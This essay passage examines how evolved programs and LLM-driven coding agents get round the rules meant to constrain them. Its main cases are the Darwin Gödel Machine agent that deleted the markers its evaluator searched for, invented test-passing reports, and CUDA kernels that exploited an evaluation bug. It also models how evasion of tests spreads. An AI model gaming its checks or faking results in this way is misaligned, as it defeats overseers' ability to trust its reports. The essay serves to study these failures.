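*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents, programs that use a language model to work on software. The system starts with one simple agent. In each round, an agent from the archive studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system scores the new agent on programming tasks and archives it if it can still edit code. The language model stays the same, so only the software around it evolves.

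After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark, up from 20 per cent. Most of this improvement seems genuine, because the same agent solved 28.9 per cent of the tasks in Polyglot, a second benchmark that played no part in its selection, while the starting agent solved 14.2 per cent. A version of *Darwin Gödel Machine* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

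When its input was very long, the language model sometimes wrote text that looked like a command and its output, such as a report that all the tests had passed, although no command had run. Zhang and colleagues did a separate run of 150 rounds to see whether the search could fix this, but the run went wrong.

The agent's software wrote markers whenever a tool ran. If the evaluator found those markers in the model's own text, it counted this as an imitated tool call. An agent earned one point if the model imitated no tool calls, and a second if the agent also used tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average over three tasks.

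One agent scored 1.67 by methods that partly worked, such as deleting the invented output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. Its code no longer wrote the markers that the evaluator searched for, although the researchers had instructed the agents not to change them.

The earlier experiments lacked this kind of constraint, an instruction that can influence which edits a language model proposes but has no effect on blind mutation. But the score did not penalize agents for ignoring the instruction, so selection favoured the edit that removed the markers. The evaluator depended on something the candidates could alter, as in the GenProg case, where a candidate deleted the answer files. The researchers could have prevented this by recording the tool calls with software outside the agent.

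The edit doesn't show whether the model anticipated its effect. Comments in the new code describe a switch to a more structured record, a kind of tidying programmers often do. The model may have considered how the evaluator worked and seen that the change would defeat it. Or it may have tidied the code for ordinary reasons, and the evaluator happened to reward the change.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents in this run, and they report that such exploits were more frequent when agents could see them. This suggests that the model's edits had something to do with the evaluator, since hiding it should otherwise have made no difference. However, they publish no figures for this comparison, and even with the functions hidden, the agents could still see the markers and the instruction to leave them alone.

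*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a web page by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, says that the system removed markers in "some cases" and describes the result as sabotage. The page also counts the invented test reports as hacking the reward function, but the unmodified language model already produced such reports, so evolution isn't needed to explain them.

The developers caught the exploit because the archive records every change in a lineage. They had also kept the archive and the choice of parents outside the agents' control. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, newer systems such as Hyperagents also let agents edit the procedure that modifies them. Their designers have to decide again which parts agents must not access.

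### The AI CUDA Engineer's speed-ups

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which translates machine-learning code into kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors) and then evolves them to run faster. The company claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

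Robert Lange and his co-authors released a dataset of all the kernels the system had discovered with their report, and outsiders who tested the kernels could not reproduce the claimed speeds. In a statement of 22 February, reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana AI credited a reader with finding that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct answers.

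Selection for speed makes such a fault especially harmful. In an invented example, the original code takes 10 milliseconds, a good kernel takes 5, and a kernel that does almost nothing takes 0.1. A working check rejects the last one. If a faulty check accepts it, it counts as 100 times faster than the original, and the good kernel, which is only twice as fast as the original, can't compete with it for selection as a parent.

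Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab has since tightened the tests in its KernelBench, the set of tasks that Sakana AI used. *KernelBench v0.1* lists common ways generated code passes without doing the work. Some programs call an existing library instead of providing a new kernel, some include a kernel but never run it, and some do nothing and get credit for what is already in memory. The lab describes these as behaviors of the models that write the code and doesn't tie them to evolution, which suggests that a model may produce loopholes without any selection.

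### How to separate the model from selection

Selection can spread a program that exploits a loophole only after an edit has produced one. If a fraction *u* of edits produce such a program, the chance that at least one of *n* edits does so is 1 − (1 − *u*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose 1 in 10,000 random edits would exploit a loophole, but 1 in 20 of a language model's edits would. Over 150 edits, the chance is about 1.5 per cent with random edits and more than 99.9 per cent with the model. Selection would favour the program in both cases once it appeared, but in the second the loophole would be found mainly because of the kind of edits the model produces.

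To measure each contribution, an experimenter could run four searches with the same evaluator and the same number of attempts:

| | No selection | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Random edits** | Random changes to the starting program | Conventional evolution |
| **Model's edits** | Independent attempts by the model | Evolution with a language model |

The experimenter would then count how many runs in each group produced a loophole. If independent attempts by the model produced as many as the full search, selection would have added little. If random edits with selection also produced them, the model's knowledge wouldn't have been necessary. To test whether the model was responding to the evaluator, the experimenter would do two more runs, one with the evaluator's code visible and one with it hidden.

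Nobody appears to have published this experiment, but researchers have run parts of it for other purposes. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares evolutionary systems with two simpler methods. One samples programs independently from a language model and keeps the best. The other shows the model earlier programs that ran successfully and asks for new ones. In every setting, at least one of the simpler methods matched or beat the evolutionary system on an equal budget. The comparison covers scores, not loopholes, but it shows that crediting evolution with whatever such a system produces is risky.

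*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On mathematical tasks, the researchers took a program from the middle of a run and automatically tuned its numerical settings, which often made it as good as the run's final program. They also found short lineages and searches that repeated previously discarded work. Long chains of improvement seem to matter less here than in Tierra.

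Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) at IBM came closest to comparing random edits with informed ones. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, they evolved programs that design error-correcting codes for quantum computers. A useful code has to protect many logical qubits (units of information) and have a large *distance*, the smallest number of errors that can corrupt the information undetected. A code with a distance of 2 can't correct even one error.

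For the comparison, the researchers ignored distance. They took the largest number of logical qubits that each method achieved at each of eight grid sizes and added these numbers up:

| Method | Candidates evaluated | Total logical qubits |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 80,000 | 299 |
| Random edits to programs, with selection | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| Language model's edits, with selection | 213,216 | 704 |

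Random edits and selection were enough to get the highest total, but only with useless codes whose distance was 2 or less. The language model's search produced some codes with a distance of 12.

The two searches had different evaluators, so this doesn't show that informed edits are less prone to loopholes. The score for the random edits did not include distance, while the model's search received estimates of it. Those estimates were sometimes 12 times too high, and the model's search exploited that weakness too. Its largest single gain in the first campaign, 40 per cent, came when the model wrote a new strategy based on a pattern it found in the best code so far. Cruz-Benito and colleagues say that their random edits could not have produced that strategy. When they later calculated the distances properly, every code of that type had a distance of 2 or 4.

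The missing experiment need not be expensive. The IBM team spent about $400 on language models for the whole project, including these comparisons.

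## What selection needs in order to get round a rule

A program that gets round a rule can spread only if a mutation or an edit produces it and it then leaves more copies than its competitors while the rule is in force. Most of the experiments so far provide evidence about the copying. The best evidence on how hard such a program is to produce comes from an Avida experiment that was not about evading rules.

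### The cases compared

The table leaves out cases in which programs broke no rule, such as Tierra's parasites and Thompson's circuit. It counts simulated physics and the disabled gripper as boundaries, because the researchers expected both to limit what any controller could do.

| Case | Constraint | What it measured | What the experimenter wanted | How programs got round it | Repair that worked |
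|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra's neutral setting | Scoring rule | Size of a program's block | Equal processor time for every instruction | Requested a block twice as long as the genome | None reported |
| Avida's test for faster mutants | Removal rule | Replication in a separate test | No faster replication in the population | Stopped replicating in the test, or computed rewarded functions only some of the time | Measuring replication in the population |
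| Avida's rewards for logic | Scoring rule | Correct 16-bit output | Computed answers | Guessed | 32-bit inputs |
| Food and poison | Scoring rule | Correct choices | Learning | Alternated between eating and refusing | Random order |
| GenProg, sorting | Scoring rule | Whether the output was in order | All the numbers, sorted | Returned an empty list | More tests |
| GenProg, stored answers | Scoring rule | Difference from the answer files | Correct output | Deleted the files | A new score or a ban on some behaviour |
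| Sims's walkers | Scoring rule | Average speed | Walking | Fell over | Letting creatures collapse before the test |
| Krčah's jumpers | Scoring rule | Height of the centre of gravity, then of one block | Jumping | Grew into towers, then somersaulted | None reported |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scoring rule | Markers in the model's text | No imitated tool calls | Stopped writing the markers | None reported |
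| Sims's swimmers | Boundary | Nothing | No free energy | Twitched small parts quickly | More accurate physics |
| Disabled gripper | Boundary | Nothing | No gripping | Forced the fingers open with the box | None reported |
| Tierra's virtual machine | Boundary | Nothing | No effect outside Tierra's memory | No report that any program did | None needed |

Each scoring rule had a loophole because it didn't measure exactly what the experimenter wanted. Lehman and colleagues give another example, from a 1997 class in which students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, opened with a move very far away. Its opponents expanded their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, so they forfeited the match.

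Ofria's removal rule in Avida measured the property he cared about, replication rate, but in a separate test rather than in the population. A removal rule therefore has to test for the forbidden property under the conditions where that property lets a program make extra copies of itself.

Most of the successful repairs brought the measurement closer to what the experimenter wanted. Avida's longer inputs were an exception, since they only removed the advantage of guessing.

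Fixing one fault sometimes only exposes another. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring each one with a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but the search then found arrangements that violated another physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

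### Why some boundaries held

A boundary can't fail by measuring the wrong thing, because it doesn't have to measure anything.

Evolution can depend on a rule like Tierra's, which stopped programs from writing in one another's memory. Ofria and Wilke describe a forerunner, Steen Rasmussen's Core World, that lacked this protection. Its programs seemed to evolve at first, but they soon copied code into one another until none could replicate properly.

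In the video game NERO, players place walls around evolving robots to teach them to go round obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them climb the vertical walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine. They went round the walls only after the developers fixed the bug.

The difference probably comes from how much each system had to compute. Tierra's machine carries out 32 simple routines, while a physics engine has to approximate every movement and collision that any body could produce, so errors can occur in many more places.

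Richard Lenski, a biologist who worked on Avida, told Discover that Avida's language acts as a quarantine, much as Ray had argued for Tierra. Creationists hoping to discredit the team's results repeatedly downloaded the software to look for mistakes in the experiments. According to Ofria, they found only minor glitches, but they weren't looking for ways out of the virtual machine.

Selection can achieve most of the benefit of a forbidden change by accumulating permitted ones. In Krčah's system, mutations could shrink a creature's body parts but never remove them. One swimming creature had inherited a large block that got in its way. Over many generations, the block shrank to the smallest permitted size and moved to where it interfered least.

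### How a removal rule favours evasion

Removal rules change which programs have an advantage. In an invented example, a system tests every program in every generation and deletes those that replicate too fast. There are three types:

- **Ordinary** programs replicate at the permitted rate and always pass.
- **Fast** programs leave 20 per cent more copies, but only 5 per cent of them pass.
- **Evaders** are fast programs that usually slow down under test conditions. The extra code costs them some speed, so they leave only 15 per cent more copies than ordinary programs, but 90 per cent of them pass.

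| Type | Copies without the rule | Share that passes | Copies with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 100% | 1.000 |
| Fast | 1.20 | 5% | 0.060 |
| Evader | 1.15 | 90% | 1.035 |

Evaders leave more copies than either of the other types only because the rule exists. Without it, fast programs would outcompete them and take over, because the evaders' extra code would only be a disadvantage.

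The ratio of evaders to ordinary programs grows by a factor of 1.035 each generation. If evaders start as 1 program in 10,000, the ratio has to grow 9,999-fold before they make up half the population, which takes about 270 generations. They reach 99 per cent about 130 generations later. The calculation leaves out the risk that the first evaders die out by chance.

At the end, the population replicates 15 per cent faster than the experimenter intended. The system still deletes a tenth of the programs in every generation, so an experimenter who looked only at the deletions might think the rule was working.

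The benefit of evasion depends on how strictly the experimenter enforces the rule. The next table shows how many copies each type leaves if the system tests only a random sample of the programs. Ordinary programs always leave 1.00.

| Share of programs tested | Fast | Evader | Type that takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.20 | 1.15 | Fast |
| 3% | 1.17 | 1.15 | Fast |
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.14 | Evader |
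| 50% | 0.63 | 1.09 | Evader |
| 100% | 0.06 | 1.04 | Evader |

If the system tests fewer than about 5 per cent of programs, evasion does a program more harm than good. As testing increases, evaders spread more slowly through a population of ordinary programs, but their advantage over other fast programs grows. When the system tests every program, an evader leaves about 17 times as many copies as a fast program that doesn't evade.

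Several changes would make the evaders decline:

- **A better test.** Evaders leave fewer copies than ordinary programs if less than 87 per cent of them pass, since 1 ÷ 1.15 is 0.87. The test catches 10 per cent of them now and would need to catch just over 13 per cent.
- **A higher cost of evasion.** If the extra code slowed evaders until they left less than 1.11 copies before the test, a 90 per cent pass rate would not be enough.
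- **Measurement in the population.** If the system measured replication where the programs compete, evaders would pass no more often than other fast programs. They would then leave about 0.06 copies.

False alarms help evaders spread faster. If the test also wrongly deleted 5 per cent of ordinary programs, evaders would make up half the population after about 110 generations instead of 270.

### Finding a program that evades

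The example starts with a population that already contains a program that evades the rule. How long a real population would take to produce such a program depends largely on how many different genomes encode one.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. The textbook solution connects each light sensor to the wheel on the opposite side, so that the robot steers smoothly. But many of their robots spun towards the light in tightening curves. Watson and Ficici found that a very large share of the possible genomes produced spinning, while the textbook solution needed a delicate balance that few genomes had.

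Those robots broke no rule, but the same reasoning applies to loopholes. Lehman and colleagues observe that a loophole is often easier to find than the intended solution. Sims's creatures needed only tall bodies in order to fall over, and GenProg could often disable a feature with one deletion.

A lack of suitable mutations can also preserve a trait that selection would otherwise remove. In experiments with Aevol, researchers evolved organisms that secreted a molecule that helped their neighbours, then increased the fitness penalty for producing it. Most populations soon lost the genes for secretion, but some kept them every time the researchers repeated the run. In those populations, the secretion genes overlapped with genes needed for metabolism, so a mutation that stopped secretion would usually damage metabolism too.

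### The evolution of a complex function

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested how Avida organisms evolve functions that need many instructions. The hardest function they rewarded, EQU (for "equals"), compares two 32-bit numbers and gives a 1 wherever their bits match. The organisms' language has only one logical instruction, NAND, which gives a 0 where both inputs have a 1 and a 1 everywhere else. Computing EQU takes at least five NAND operations, plus instructions to move intermediate results around. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

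Each run began with 3,600 copies of an organism that could replicate but couldn't compute any logical function, and lasted about 16,000 generations. In the standard runs, the researchers rewarded all nine functions and gave larger rewards for harder ones. The simplest functions doubled an organism's processor speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32. In other runs, they removed some of the rewards for simpler functions.

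| Functions rewarded | Runs | Runs in which EQU evolved |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved it, even though they went through more genomes than the standard ones, an average of 21.5 million against 12.2 million, because their genomes tended to be shorter and replicated faster. However, no particular simpler function was essential. The researchers tried 36 combinations of missing rewards, and EQU evolved at least once under each.

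The researchers traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. A single mutation completed EQU, but the function then depended on 35 of the organism's 60 instructions. Of those 35, 22 also took part in simpler functions. Selection had already preserved much of the code because it was useful for those simpler functions.

Fifty failures don't prove that EQU could never evolve without the other rewards. If it evolved in 5 per cent of such runs, 50 failures in a row would still happen about 8 per cent of the time. The success rate also depends on the set-up. Ofria told Discover that when he repeated the experiment with all the rewards but a limited supply of input numbers, EQU evolved in every run, in a fifth of the time. He suspected this was because several types of organism now coexisted.

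The EQU experiment suggests that an evasion requiring dozens of instructions will be rare unless parts of it are useful on their own. It doesn't measure how easily programs evade rules, because EQU was a task the researchers wanted organisms to perform. The most intricate evasion in the table, the doubled block in Tierra, took at least two coordinated changes, but nobody recorded whether each step was useful.

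### Waiting for several mutations

A short calculation shows why the steps in between matter so much. Suppose that getting round a rule takes *k* particular mutations and that all of them have to occur in the same offspring. If each has a probability *u* per offspring, the chance of getting all *k* together is *u*<sup>*k*</sup>. A population of *N* programs produces about *N* offspring per generation, so:

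**average wait ≈ 1 ÷ (*N* × *u*<sup>*k*</sup>) generations**

The table uses *N* = 3,600, the population size in the EQU experiment, and *u* = 0.001. In that experiment, a copying error made a particular substitution with a probability of 0.0001, so *u* = 0.001 suits a step that any of ten substitutions could provide.

| Mutations needed (*k*) | Wait if all occur in one offspring | Wait if they can accumulate at no cost |
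|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 generations | 0.28 generations |
| 2 | 280 generations | about 20 generations |
| 5 | 280 billion generations | about 600 generations |

Each extra mutation that must occur at the same time makes the wait a thousand times longer. Five simultaneous mutations would take about 17 million times as long as one of the EQU runs.

The last column assumes that the intermediate steps are neutral, meaning that they neither help nor harm. It comes from formulas in Schweinsberg (2008), *The waiting time for m mutations*, which models a population of fixed size whose members pick up mutations one at a time. A neutral mutant can leave descendants, and any of these can acquire the next mutation. After *t* generations, the expected number of individuals with *k* mutations is about:

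***N* × (*ut*)<sup>*k*</sup> ÷ *k*!**

Here *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*, so 5! is 120. For five mutations, the expected number reaches one after about 500 generations. Many lineages die out by chance along the way, and Schweinsberg's formula for this case accounts for that, giving a typical wait of about 600 generations. These figures are rough because the formulas strictly apply only to very large populations.

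Intermediate steps can also be harmful. Biologists say a population crosses a *fitness valley* when it gets through harmful steps, and a plateau when the steps are neutral. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) analyse both in *The Rate at Which Asexual Populations Cross Fitness Valleys*. Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, a commentary on the EQU experiment, give a simple estimate of the rate for two mutations, which occur at rates *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>. If the first reduces fitness by a fraction *s*, it lasts for about 1/*s* generations, and the second has to occur within that time. Pairs therefore become established at a rate of about *u*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub>/*s*.

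In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced in the EQU experiment, the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed a simpler function and more than halved the organism's fitness. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 successful populations depended on a harmful mutation in this way.

Barton and Zuidema point out that Avida's mutation rate is high, and that most real organisms mutate too rarely for such pairs of mutations to be common. Variety in the population also helps. According to *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty*, a population in which mutations take over one at a time can cross a fitness valley only if both mutations arise in a single generation, while a population spread over many genotypes crosses more easily.

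The estimate also shows how the evaders in the earlier example would probably arise. An evader needs both speed and a response to the test, and a lineage can acquire them in either order. If speed comes first, the rule deletes 95 per cent of the fast programs. Fast programs then leave 0.06 copies each on average, so *s* is 0.94.

If the response comes first, as it may have done in Avida, the program passes the test and its only disadvantage is the extra code, which reduces its copies by about 4 per cent, so *s* is about 0.04. This route produces evaders more than 20 times as often. A rule that deletes only fast programs doesn't block this route. To block it, the experimenter would have to look for the response itself, for example by comparing each program's behaviour in the test and in the population.

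### What the 2018 collection can establish

Many of these cases are known mainly through Lehman and colleagues' collection. The organizers used digital-evolution mailing lists to ask for anecdotes, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for a "greatest hits" selection. The researchers behind the chosen submissions became co-authors. A result could appear only if it surprised someone who remembered it and sent it in, and if the organizers liked it. An experiment in which a rule worked as planned therefore had little chance of being included.

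Of the collection's 27 headed entries, 11 are listed under misspecified fitness functions or exploited bugs. The others describe evolved art and design, parallels with biology, and legitimate solutions that surprised the researchers.

Ordinary research papers have the opposite bias. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually fix the fault, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. The collection reports some of the missing cases, but it can't show how many there are or how many experiments had no such problem.

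Lehman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that surprise in digital evolution is common. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that programs got round constraints in many unrelated systems, which different groups built for different purposes. They leave the question of how often surprises happen to future work, such as a survey of researchers, and note that a survey would also depend on people reporting their own surprise.

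Working out how often evolved programs get round a rule requires a count of all attempts, including those in which nothing unusual happened. The closest thing to such a count is the 2015 re-examination of GenProg, which checked all 414 patches its developers had reported and found 5 correct. That figure covers one system with weak tests and leaves out runs that produced no patch.

The collection has no story of a program breaking out of its virtual machine. Such a story would have been an obvious choice for organizers collecting surprises, so its absence is some evidence that the virtual machines in Tierra and Avida contained their programs. It is weaker evidence about more complicated software, because both systems normally used only a few dozen simple instructions, which left little room for a fault.

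## Whether selection can do the work of intent

The evaders in the earlier calculation spread without wanting anything. When a person gets around a rule, though, intent usually explains how they did it. If selection can produce the same result, either it performs some of the same functions as intent, or those functions aren't needed to get around a rule.

Suppose a town has 1,000 restaurants, each of which cleans its kitchen one day a week. Health inspectors visit every restaurant once a year, always on a Tuesday, and close any with a dirty kitchen. The owners know this, so they clean on Tuesdays.

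In a second town, nobody knows when the inspectors come. Every year 1,000 new restaurants replace the old ones, and each copies the cleaning day of a restaurant that passed. One in 20 copies it wrongly and cleans on another day. In a typical year, about 950 restaurants in this town also end up cleaning on Tuesdays.

In the first town, intent contributes three things:

- **Finding a means.** An owner who wants to stay open works out that cleaning on Tuesdays will achieve it.
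- **Persisting after a setback.** If the inspectors start coming on Thursdays, the owners hear about the first closures and change their cleaning day.
- **Foresight.** Owners who learn of the change in advance can prepare for it. They can also put up with a cost now, such as closing for building work, because it will pay off later.

In the second town, restaurants come to clean on inspection day without anyone working out that they should, as long as some restaurant already cleans on Tuesdays. When the inspectors switch to Thursdays, about eight restaurants happen to clean that day, and the inspectors close the other 992. The next year, about 950 clean on Thursdays. If copying had been perfect, none would have passed after the switch. Announcing the change in advance would not have helped, because announcements don't affect when restaurants in this town clean.

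### Reasons that no organism represents

Dennett has argued that evolved behaviour can have reasons that the organism doesn't represent. He calls them *free-floating rationales*. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest because this removes rivals for its adoptive parents' attention, but the chick presumably doesn't know this.

Dennett's *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* takes its title from a critic who objected in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, to make a perfect machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it". Dennett thinks Darwin discovered exactly this, and that Alan Turing made a similar discovery about machines that calculate without knowing what arithmetic is.

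Dennett also distinguishes between "why" meaning how something came about and "why" meaning what it is for. Both questions have answers for Ofria's Avida organisms, which stopped replicating when they read the numbers used in his test. The response came about because a mutation produced it and the mutant's descendants multiplied. It was for passing the test, in the sense that passing let those descendants multiply.

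The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander made this sense of "for" more exact. On their *selected-effects* accounts, the function of a trait is whatever past effect led selection to favour it. Applied to the digital cases, this definition excludes some behaviour that looks purposeful:

- The first organism to stop on the test's numbers did so by accident, so stopping had no function yet. It acquired one when the lineage spread because of it.
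- The GenProg candidate that deleted the answer files gained no advantage over its rivals, so the deletion had no function, although it looked like sabotage.
- The mixing of code by Tierra's parasites had no function either, because it was only a side effect of their copying.

Dennett and Millikan disagree about how definite these functions are. The function of the halting response could have been to stop at certain numbers, to stop in the test or to escape deletion. Dennett holds that when the history supports several descriptions equally well, no further fact decides between them. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan traces the disagreement to Dennett's view that a design's purposes must always be interpreted as if a mind lay behind them, which leaves the interpreter some freedom.

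For someone trying to enforce a rule, the disagreement matters less than it seems. All three descriptions fit the same history, and all three organisms would have behaved identically in Ofria's original test. To predict what happens when the test changes, an experimenter needs to know what the code responds to, and can find out by feeding it different numbers.

Selection does less than an inventor, however. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, concedes that selection "can only filter", so nothing guarantees that a suitable response will appear. In his example, a biologist might predict that snails castrated by a parasite will evolve the best available response, but Dennett thinks the theory allows other outcomes. The parasites might wipe out the snails and therefore die out too, or the two might continue in a fairly stable cycle.

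Dennett adds that human engineers differ from selection only in degree, because some engineers work from habit and adopt whatever solution occurs to them. Some engineers do work that way, but a large difference in degree can still matter. An engineer who understands a test can rule out thousands of designs without building any. Selection in Avida could reject a design only after a mutation had produced it and the organism had run. When a language model writes the changes, it can rule out some designs before they run, so finding a solution no longer depends on selection alone.

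### Whether a population can pursue a goal

In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) describe two signature features of goal-directed systems, persistence and plasticity, which they take from the philosopher Ernest Nagel and the earlier work of Gerd Sommerhoff. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance. Plasticity is the ability to find the same course from different starting points. A torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship has both, since it corrects its heading when a current pushes it aside and can start from many positions.

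Neither feature requires the system to represent its goal. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, counts thermostats, torpedoes, developing embryos, people and the evolutionary process itself among seemingly goal-directed systems. In his view, each involves something that moves within a larger structure that directs it. For example, the sound of a target ship's engines surrounds a torpedo and guides it from wherever it is. In evolution, a population's surroundings determine which variants leave more offspring.

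Ofria's population has some claim to persistence, because his first repair slowed the rise in its replication rates but didn't stop it.

The evidence for this is limited. Lehman and colleagues don't report whether Ofria kept the same population after the repair or started a new one. If he started a new one, the second rise would be a sign of plasticity, since a different population took the same course. One episode also can't show how reliably either happens. An experimenter could measure this by saving a population that has evolved to pass the test, making 50 copies, changing the test for each and recording how many start to speed up again and how soon.

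The 2003 Avida experiment offers better evidence of plasticity. EQU evolved under all 36 combinations of missing rewards, so populations could reach it by many routes. But EQU evolved in fewer than half of the standard runs, which would be a poor success rate for a goal-directed device such as a torpedo.

After Ofria changed the test, the population recovered because organisms whose code worked under the new conditions left more descendants. No individual organism recovered. One that stopped at the old test's numbers kept stopping at them, even though doing so no longer protected it. Likewise, no restaurant in the second town changed its cleaning day. An organism might be persistent in some smaller respect, such as returning to its copying loop after computing a function, but that wouldn't help it get past a new test.

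The population can therefore meet the criterion even when none of its members do. But the criterion is easy to meet. Nagel noticed that a ball released at the lip of a bowl would meet it, because the ball ends up at the bottom wherever it starts and returns there after a push. He added a condition to exclude such cases. Under McShea's approach, the ball is goal-directed, but only very slightly.

Persistence is weak evidence of intent, though it does show that an evasion can survive a setback without anyone trying to continue it. The population was also evolving towards faster replication, not towards defeating Ofria. If he had removed the rule, organisms that kept computing the functions without responding to the test would have done at least as well as those that responded to it.

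### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that accounts like Dennett's and Millikan's credited selection with a power it couldn't have. In *Against Darwinism*, he writes that he set out to criticize evolutionary psychology and found that his real target was a tension between Darwinism and theories that are *intensional*, with an "s".

A statement is intensional if replacing one description with another of the same thing can make it false. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, and Jocasta was his mother, but he didn't want to marry his mother. The replacement fails because the statement is about how Oedipus thought of her.

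*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) presents Fodor's argument as starting from the claim that explanations by natural selection have to say there was selection *for* a trait. Such statements are also intensional. Every heart that pumps blood also makes a thumping noise, yet biologists say there was selection for pumping and not for thumping. A breeder can favour one of two traits that always occur together by having it in mind, but natural selection has no mind, and Fodor could not see how else it would favour one.

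*On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution* is a point-by-point reply to Fodor by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. It includes Fodor's own summary, in which he says that Darwin's defenders in practice have to claim that there are laws of selection or that a mind intervenes. Harnad replies that "select for" simply refers to whatever improves reproductive success in a given environment, and that a trait that does so can carry another trait along with it.

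This reply relies on Sober's earlier distinction between selection *of* objects and selection *for* properties. *From Toys to Games* describes the child's toy he used to illustrate it. The toy contains balls of different sizes and colours, and several platforms with holes that get narrower towards the bottom. When the toy is shaken, only the smallest balls reach the base. If all the smallest balls are green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. They would still reach the base if they were painted red, but not if they were made bigger.

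The property selected for is the one that determines which balls get through, and anyone can identify it by changing one property at a time, without appealing to a mind. In later work with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, Fodor didn't deny that one of two linked traits could cause reproductive success, but he did deny that the theory of natural selection could make use of that fact.

Ofria's first repair was an experiment of this kind, although he didn't intend it as one. In his original set-up, stopping at certain numbers was the same behaviour as stopping in the test. After he randomized the inputs, stopping at those numbers no longer meant stopping in the test, and it lost its advantage. The response had spread because it made organisms stop while the system was measuring them.

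Fodor's problem does occur in digital evolution. When two properties always occur together in the candidates, a score can't favour one over the other. A correct sorting program returns all its numbers and returns nothing out of order. Those two properties stopped occurring together when GenProg produced the program that returned an empty list, which had nothing out of order but was missing the numbers.

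The engineers in that case knew what sorting was, but their knowledge had no effect on which candidates GenProg kept, because the algorithm used only the test results. So even when somebody intends a process to select for one property, what it does select for depends on which properties affect what gets copied. This counts against the idea that a mind determines what a process selects for.

### Weeds that came to resemble rice

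Farmers have carried out a similar experiment with barnyard grass, one of the most common weeds in rice fields. For centuries, Asian farmers weeded paddies by hand and pulled up the plants that didn't look like rice. They intended to get rid of barnyard grass, but in effect they removed only the plants they could recognize, and some of the weed came to look like rice.

Biologists call this *Vavilovian mimicry*, after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov. In *Crop Mimicry in Weeds*, Spencer Barrett (1983) compared the leaves and stems of rice with those of two forms of barnyard grass, one of them a rice mimic. Before flowering, the mimic looked more like rice than like the other barnyard grass, its close relative.

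Genetic evidence came later, when Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Genomic evidence of human selection on Vavilovian mimicry*, sequenced barnyard grass from the Yangtze basin and compared plants that resembled rice with plants that didn't. The mimics' shoots grow more upright, like those of young rice, while the shoots of ordinary barnyard grass spread outwards. The researchers found that the mimics had descended from the ordinary form, perhaps as recently as 1,000 years ago, after a period when their population was small. Parts of the genome that showed signs of selection contained 87 genes thought to affect the plant's shape, including one that controls the angle of its shoots.

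These results show that selection changed the weed's shape. Hand weeding is the inferred cause, based on where the plants grew and what they came to look like. Upright growth might also help a plant compete for light in a crowded field, but the known history of weeding more easily explains the weed's overall resemblance to the crop.

Only the farmers had any intent in this case; the grass wasn't trying to fool them. Their eyesight acted as the test, so the more carefully they looked, the more closely a plant had to resemble rice to survive. Unlike Ofria's organisms, which responded to being tested, the mimics grew to look like rice whether or not a farmer came by.

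### Treating selection itself as the agent

If neither the grass nor the Avida organism had any intent, one could still attribute intent to selection. Dennett often writes of what "Mother Nature" had in mind. He insists that selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he thinks biologists can't identify functions without talking roughly this way.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Samir Okasha (2018) distinguishes two easily confused ways of thinking about agency in evolution. A biologist may treat an evolved organism as if it were an agent with a goal, such as reproduction, and treat its traits as means to that goal. A biologist may also treat selection itself as an agent that picks the best of the available variants. Okasha thinks the first can be justified when an organism's traits work together towards a single goal, but he is much more critical of the second.

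The digital cases support his view. In Avida, Ofria's test deleted fast mutants, so it helped determine which organisms left descendants. The test was therefore part of selection, and selection also spread the organisms that got past it. If selection were an agent, it would have been enforcing the rule and evading it at once. This problem doesn't arise if we say only that some organisms left more descendants than others while the rule was in force.

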